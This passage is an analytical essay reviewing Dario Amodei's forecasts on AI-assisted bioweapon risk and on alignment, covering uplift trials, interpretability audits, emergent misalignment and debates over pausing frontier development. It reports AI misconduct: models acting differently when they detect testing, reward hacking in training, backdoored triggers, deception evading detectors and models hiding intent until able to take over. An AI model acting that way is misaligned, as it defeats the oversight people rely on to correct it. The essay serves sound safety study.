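The practical issue in this argument was open weights. A company can screen what its own chatbot produces and improve the screening later, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic warned that attackers could adapt open models for harmful work once sufficiently capable ones were available. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such risks were overstated and saw regulating open-source AI as the greater danger.

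### What later tests found

Researchers soon ran the comparison that 1a3orn had wanted. RAND (2024), a research institute, had teams play hostile groups planning a biological attack. It randomly assigned some teams to use a language model and the internet, and the others to use only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023, when Amodei thought the danger had barely begun.

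The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 comes closer to what he described, because its questions concern laboratory work that has gone wrong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities. But o3 scored only 43.8%, while the experts averaged 22.1%.

Anthropic meanwhile tested whether its models helped novices to plan. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* (2025) describes a small trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in which people with the model did somewhat better than people without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In the next trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Such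 trials had only about eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Because of this result, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, which include automatic filters for dangerous biological content and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain biological weapons, which requires less evidence than finding that it would. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its ChatGPT agent in July.

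Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study on computer-based tasks, with 57 novices and eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which shows that the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

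*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that, unlike the evidence above, involved laboratory work. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory, from June to August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. All had internet access, and 77 also had the leading models of the time, with the safety filters switched off.

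Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds, so it doesn't show that models were useless. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

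The participants' experience helps explain the gap between this trial and the computer-based one. Models often proposed the wrong genetic sequences or reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some manual skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. The cell-culture result also fits poorly with Amodei's argument. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the people without a model managed it, so some tacit knowledge was evidently already on the web.

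Anthropic had earlier said that it could not rule out the risk. By late 2026, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), it was treating several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company had moved on to testing for a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to create new weapons.

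Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that the company had not clearly said what result would have triggered the threshold.

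### How the forecast turned out

If Amodei meant that models would know the tacit steps, he was largely right, and early. By mid-2025, models could answer troubleshooting questions better than most specialists. The testimony's phrase "all the missing pieces" overstated what those models could do, given the errors they made in the laboratory trial.

If he meant that novices would do measurably better, his warning held for work at a computer, where they did much better. In the laboratory they did modestly better at most. The laboratory trial ended in the first month of the window Amodei gave, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

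No public evidence shows that people who could not have carried out an attack before can do so now. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. These may be the most important obstacles, as 1a3orn suspected. Anthropic's current classification of its models implies that the models remove a real obstacle, but this is the company's own judgement, based partly on tests that outsiders can't inspect.

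Nobody has reported a large-scale biological attack that relied on AI, but this is only weak evidence against the warning. Amodei forecast what would happen without guardrails, and the leading companies had put guardrails in place by the time the period he forecast began. Attacks are also so rare that a year without one would be likely even if AI had raised the risk. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1% without AI and AI doubled it, the chance of a year with no attack would fall only from 99% to 98%.

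It would be just as hasty to credit the safeguards, because 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of early and mid-2025. Stricter filters can also hinder medical work, which uses the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. In August 2026 the company changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Biomedical organisations can apply separately for a version with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

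Open-weight models allow no such arrangement, because users can remove the developer's safeguards. The laboratory trial comes closest to measuring that situation, since its models ran without filters. It found no large benefit to novices, which supports 1a3orn's view of mid-2025 models. Later systems may do more for the user. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects AI agents to start running specialised biological software for people and explaining the results in ordinary language. Most of that software is open source and has no guardrails. With such an agent, a beginner could get help without knowing which question to ask, but would still have to do the laboratory work.

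## Alignment by degrees, and the case for building frontier models

Amodei expected the first serious danger to come from people misusing models, and thought that trouble with alignment "might not be very far behind". He linked the two, telling Patel that if a model could take over the world by itself, a small group that controlled it could have it take over on their behalf. Patel pointed out that this assumes some good news, since somebody has got the model to obey. Amodei answered that any plan that ends well has to solve both problems, however hard alignment turns out to be.

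### Juggling and the Riemann hypothesis

When Patel asked how long it would take to solve alignment, Amodei said people often wrongly think of it as a single problem that somebody will one day solve, like the Riemann hypothesis.

Amodei's own worry was that developers would eventually build models that act on their own and that nobody could stop if the models set out to destroy humanity, and that developers were bad at controlling the models they already had. His example of poor control was the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which called itself Sydney, threatened people and showed an obsessive personality that nobody had intended. He thought this was enough to justify real worry without the more elaborate theory that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power.

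He also said that a model can answer a million questions sensibly and then do something crazy on the next one. Ordinary testing gives only limited assurance against such failures. If testers try a million random prompts and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A model that answers a billion prompts could still fail about 3,000 times, and even this bound assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones.

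Amodei rejected both "doom by default" and "alignment by default". He called the outcome "kind of statistical". The methods of 2023, he said, might produce Sydney or Claude, depending on details that developers only partly understood. He compared the task to juggling. He could juggle three balls and would certainly drop five, but people get better with practice. Within two or three years, he hoped for better ways to diagnose whether a model was good or bad, and for training methods that would also work on stronger models. Developers would then start to reduce the probability of things going wrong.

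Amodei said his picture of alignment might still be "just as bad" as the usual one. Patel offered him three possibilities: slightly improved versions of existing methods would be enough, the problem was hard but a big company could solve it, or it was basically impossible for present-day civilisation. Amodei wouldn't give odds and said only that all three deserved serious consideration. He was more interested in what evidence would make one more likely than another. He would become pessimistic if researchers looked inside models and saw that problems "tend to get moved around instead of being stamped out". He deserves credit for naming something that would change his mind, but in 2023 nobody had the tools to observe it.

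### Interpretability as a test set

The tools he had in mind come from mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Amodei compared its role to that of a test set in ordinary machine learning, where engineers fit a model to a training set and then measure it on a test set it has never seen. He regarded all alignment methods as an extended training set, including RL from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the score, and Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the training. Interpretability would be the extended test set. He also likened it to an X-ray that might show what a model would do in situations nobody had tried.

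He insisted that developers must never train against the X-ray. If training penalises a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception inside it, the model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive in a way the detector misses. Developers can then no longer use the detector to tell which has happened. Repeatedly using the detector to choose between models causes some of the same damage. If it misses 10% of bad models, and a developer keeps producing bad variants until one passes, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 88%, assuming the misses are independent. Amodei accepted this danger but thought it weaker, because people choosing among models select much less strongly for undetected deception than automated training does.

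By April 2025 Amodei was more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts people can recognise, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion of them. He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

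Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he also thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the MRI could easily come years after the models for which it is most needed, which is why he called it a race.

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disputed the larger hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that interpretability tools capture only part of what a model computes, and that failing to find deception is poor evidence that there is none. He still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence. Amodei took a similar position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he wanted safety to come from several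 independent methods, including looking inside the model. Independence matters because two checks that each miss 20% of dangerous models together miss 4% if their failures are unrelated, but up to 20% if their failures overlap.

Anthropic now uses interpretability in pre-release audits to look for deception, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently under evaluation. Amodei writes in his essay that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it no longer treated the situation as an evaluation, it behaved worse, so tests of behaviour alone would have given too favourable a picture. Unlike a medical scan, however, these audits have no known error rates, because researchers have no large collection of models that became deceptive in ordinary training to check them against.

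### Small causes and wide effects

Amodei said in 2023 that a developer could get something slightly wrong without realising it was connected to something else. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found a case of this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model about other subjects.

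On eight chosen questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. On a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the effect is real, but the best-known figure comes from questions that were more likely to show it.

The control experiments are more informative than the headline number. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not only on the code itself. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared, so tests without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

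This supports Amodei's claim about unexpected connections, though training on 6,000 deliberately bad examples is not a small slip. Amodei describes an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to an accident. In real production training environments, Claude was told not to cheat but was able to. After cheating, it adopted other destructive behaviours, as though it had concluded that it was a "bad person". Anthropic solved this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would reveal flaws in the environments. As in the security-class control, the same act affected the model's character differently when the instructions gave it a different meaning.

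*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, looked inside models with emergent misalignment and traced much of the effect to a feature associated with a toxic character. It also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. This is about as close as anyone has come to the process Amodei described in 2023, in which researchers look inside a model to find a fault and then repair it through training. It is also some evidence against his pessimistic scenario, since the training reduced the problem. However, the researchers already knew the models were misaligned before they looked inside.

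### When the first failure is final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the idea of learning by practice. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into the time before a system could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can learn from failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, under conditions they have never tested. The book compares this to space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch and which often fail despite careful work on the ground.

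Suppose that practice halves the chance of a serious failure with each generation of models, from 32% to 1% after five generations. If the next model is the first that could take over, the 1% figure is useful only if it still applies. Yudkowsky and Soares think it doesn't, because a much more capable system has options that no earlier one had, including behaving well until it can take over.

Amodei had partly anticipated this in 2023. He noted that the most worried people expected weaker models to seem aligned, so he would learn less from the next Claude's good behaviour than from an X-ray of the model. He also wanted developers to about double computing power at each step and then test for early warning signs, such as whether a model could open a cloud computing account and earn money. Small steps narrow the gap between before and after, but they cannot close it if the skill that matters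 appears abruptly, as he had seen other skills do.

He gave a fuller answer in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof and assume that a model will have one narrow goal and pursue it by whatever means work best. Real models, he wrote, inherit many humanlike motivations and characters from the text they learn from. Later training mostly selects among these characters, and can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so that it doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone. He therefore denied that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable. But he accepted that it was a real risk and that some strange behaviour could become persistent and destructive.

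Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. He argued that a superintelligence with a hundred goals is as dangerous as one whose only goal is paperclips, and that writers use the single goal because it is easier to explain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that piece thought Amodei's main error was calling single-mindedness a hidden assumption when the pessimists had argued for it as a conclusion. Harlan Stewart objected that Amodei expected superhuman systems within years, yet implied that this left enough time for trial and error.

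Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals, but this doesn't refute Amodei's other point, that training can shape the means a model uses as well as its ends. Mowshowitz answers that power is useful to an agent with almost any values, and that the psychological complexity of current models is a way of coping with their limitations and will disappear as those limitations do. Nobody has evidence about systems far beyond human ability that would settle this.

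Amodei himself conceded some of this. He wrote that hidden traps in training seem particularly likely to cause harm when models go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things they can do expands so much. That is close to the point at which Yudkowsky and Soares say practice stops helping. The remaining disagreement is mostly about odds. Amodei called the odds "good" if people act decisively, and in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he again rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complained that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, because care obviously changes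 the risk, but that does not mean the available care is enough.

### Two snakes

If alignment improves with practice, it matters a lot which models people practise on. Amodei described safety and scale as two snakes coiled around each other. In 2018 he and colleagues at OpenAI had worked on "debate", in which two models argue and a person judges the result. The idea could be described in a paper, but models could not argue coherently enough to use it well. Even interpretability, which he had expected to need large models least, had begun to depend on strong models to label the parts of weaker ones. He concluded that a safety company has to work on frontier models.

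The research on emergent misalignment supports only part of this argument. Betley and colleagues found a weaker effect in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo than in GPT-4o, so studying a more capable model did help. But they trained GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sells to the public. Later the same year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers need access to good models, which doesn't require owning the company that makes them. The stronger case for ownership is that outsiders usually can't see a model before its release or change how its developer trains it.

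Patel asked how Anthropic would keep up when a training run cost $10 billion. Amodei saw three possibilities. Anthropic could fall behind if staying at the frontier cost too much, though he doubted that it would then learn fast enough. It could stay at the frontier and accept the harm this did. He thought that harm was smaller than it looked because of what he called the race to the top, in which a company that adopts safety practices pushes its rivals to do the same. Or the danger might become serious enough that companies or governments decided to slow down, which he said Anthropic supported.

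Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's work had downsides, since it was "causing GPUs to exist" and drawing physicists into AI. But he said the company had not caused the acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. His claim holds up for the company. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic had a version of Claude that year but did not release it until March 2023. The claim is weaker for Anthropic's founders, several of whom had built GPT-3 and measured the scaling laws that made such products look worth the money.

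In spring 2023, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many published tests, and people disputed whether the release broke a promise. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a 2022 conversation with Amodei that left the impression that Anthropic would study frontier models but release only second-best ones. Others remembered something similar. Anthropic's defenders pointed out that the company had never published such a commitment.

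Mikhail Samin, in *Unless Its Governance Changes, Anthropic Is Untrustworthy* (2025), treats the episode as part of a pattern in which Anthropic's leaders let people expect restraint that the leaders were not bound to show. He also criticises the company's lobbying against parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. Recollections of private talks are weak evidence that Anthropic broke a promise, but better evidence that people supported it because of beliefs it did not correct.

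### The race to the top and the calls to slow down

The race to the top has had some success. Amodei told Patel that rivals took up interpretability after Anthropic used it to attract recruits. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for stronger models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued similar frameworks within a year. In September 2026 Amodei committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling this "a great idea" in reply and promising to do the same.

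None of these practices requires a company to fall behind. The original scaling policy did, because it committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause alone. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Time also reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but the race to the top still failed where it mattered most, because the leader abandoned its most demanding commitment when nobody copied it.

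Amodei's view of slowing AI development moved back and forth. In 2023 he supported it, even if a company had to act unilaterally. In a January 2026 essay, he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue. He saw room only for a "slight moderation", using the lead that chip export restrictions might give democracies. He also wrote there that legislation was the only solution to companies' uneven safety practices. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

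In his November essay, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Governments could block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He still opposed a general pause. If a new generation took six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by half. If it took a month, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long, so the rule would slow progress most when AI was speeding up its own development.

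David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In October he had made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier. At the prices used earlier for a run of 10^26, that is about $14 million of computing, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The objection to the threshold is therefore reasonable, but it does not show that the motive is capture, since the November proposals would slow Anthropic too, and a higher threshold would resolve the complaint.

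Sacks had made a harder point in September, when he answered Amodei's first essay with "go ahead, you guys are the frontier", as Saunders (2026) reports in *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*. Dave Karpf, who wants much more regulation than Sacks does, also doubts that Anthropic can be trusted to restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race while calling for restraint. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank regulators, because bank regulators can impose penalties.

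Amodei's best reply is that he has asked for such penalties and not received them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that safety was the companies' responsibility. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That leaves the question of what Anthropic should do without a law. Time reported two conditions for a delay. The first, that Anthropic leads, has been met if Karpf is right, and the second depends on the company's own judgement of the danger.

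Many of its employees seem to have reached that judgement already. Drawing on more than two dozen sources for Axios, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Tests had shown that some of these models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

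Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The first point is correct and awkward for the company's strategy. Keeping a model from the public prevents most misuse, but a misaligned model could do harm from inside the laboratory, where it writes code and helps to train its successor. Amodei argues that safety researchers need to have the model there.
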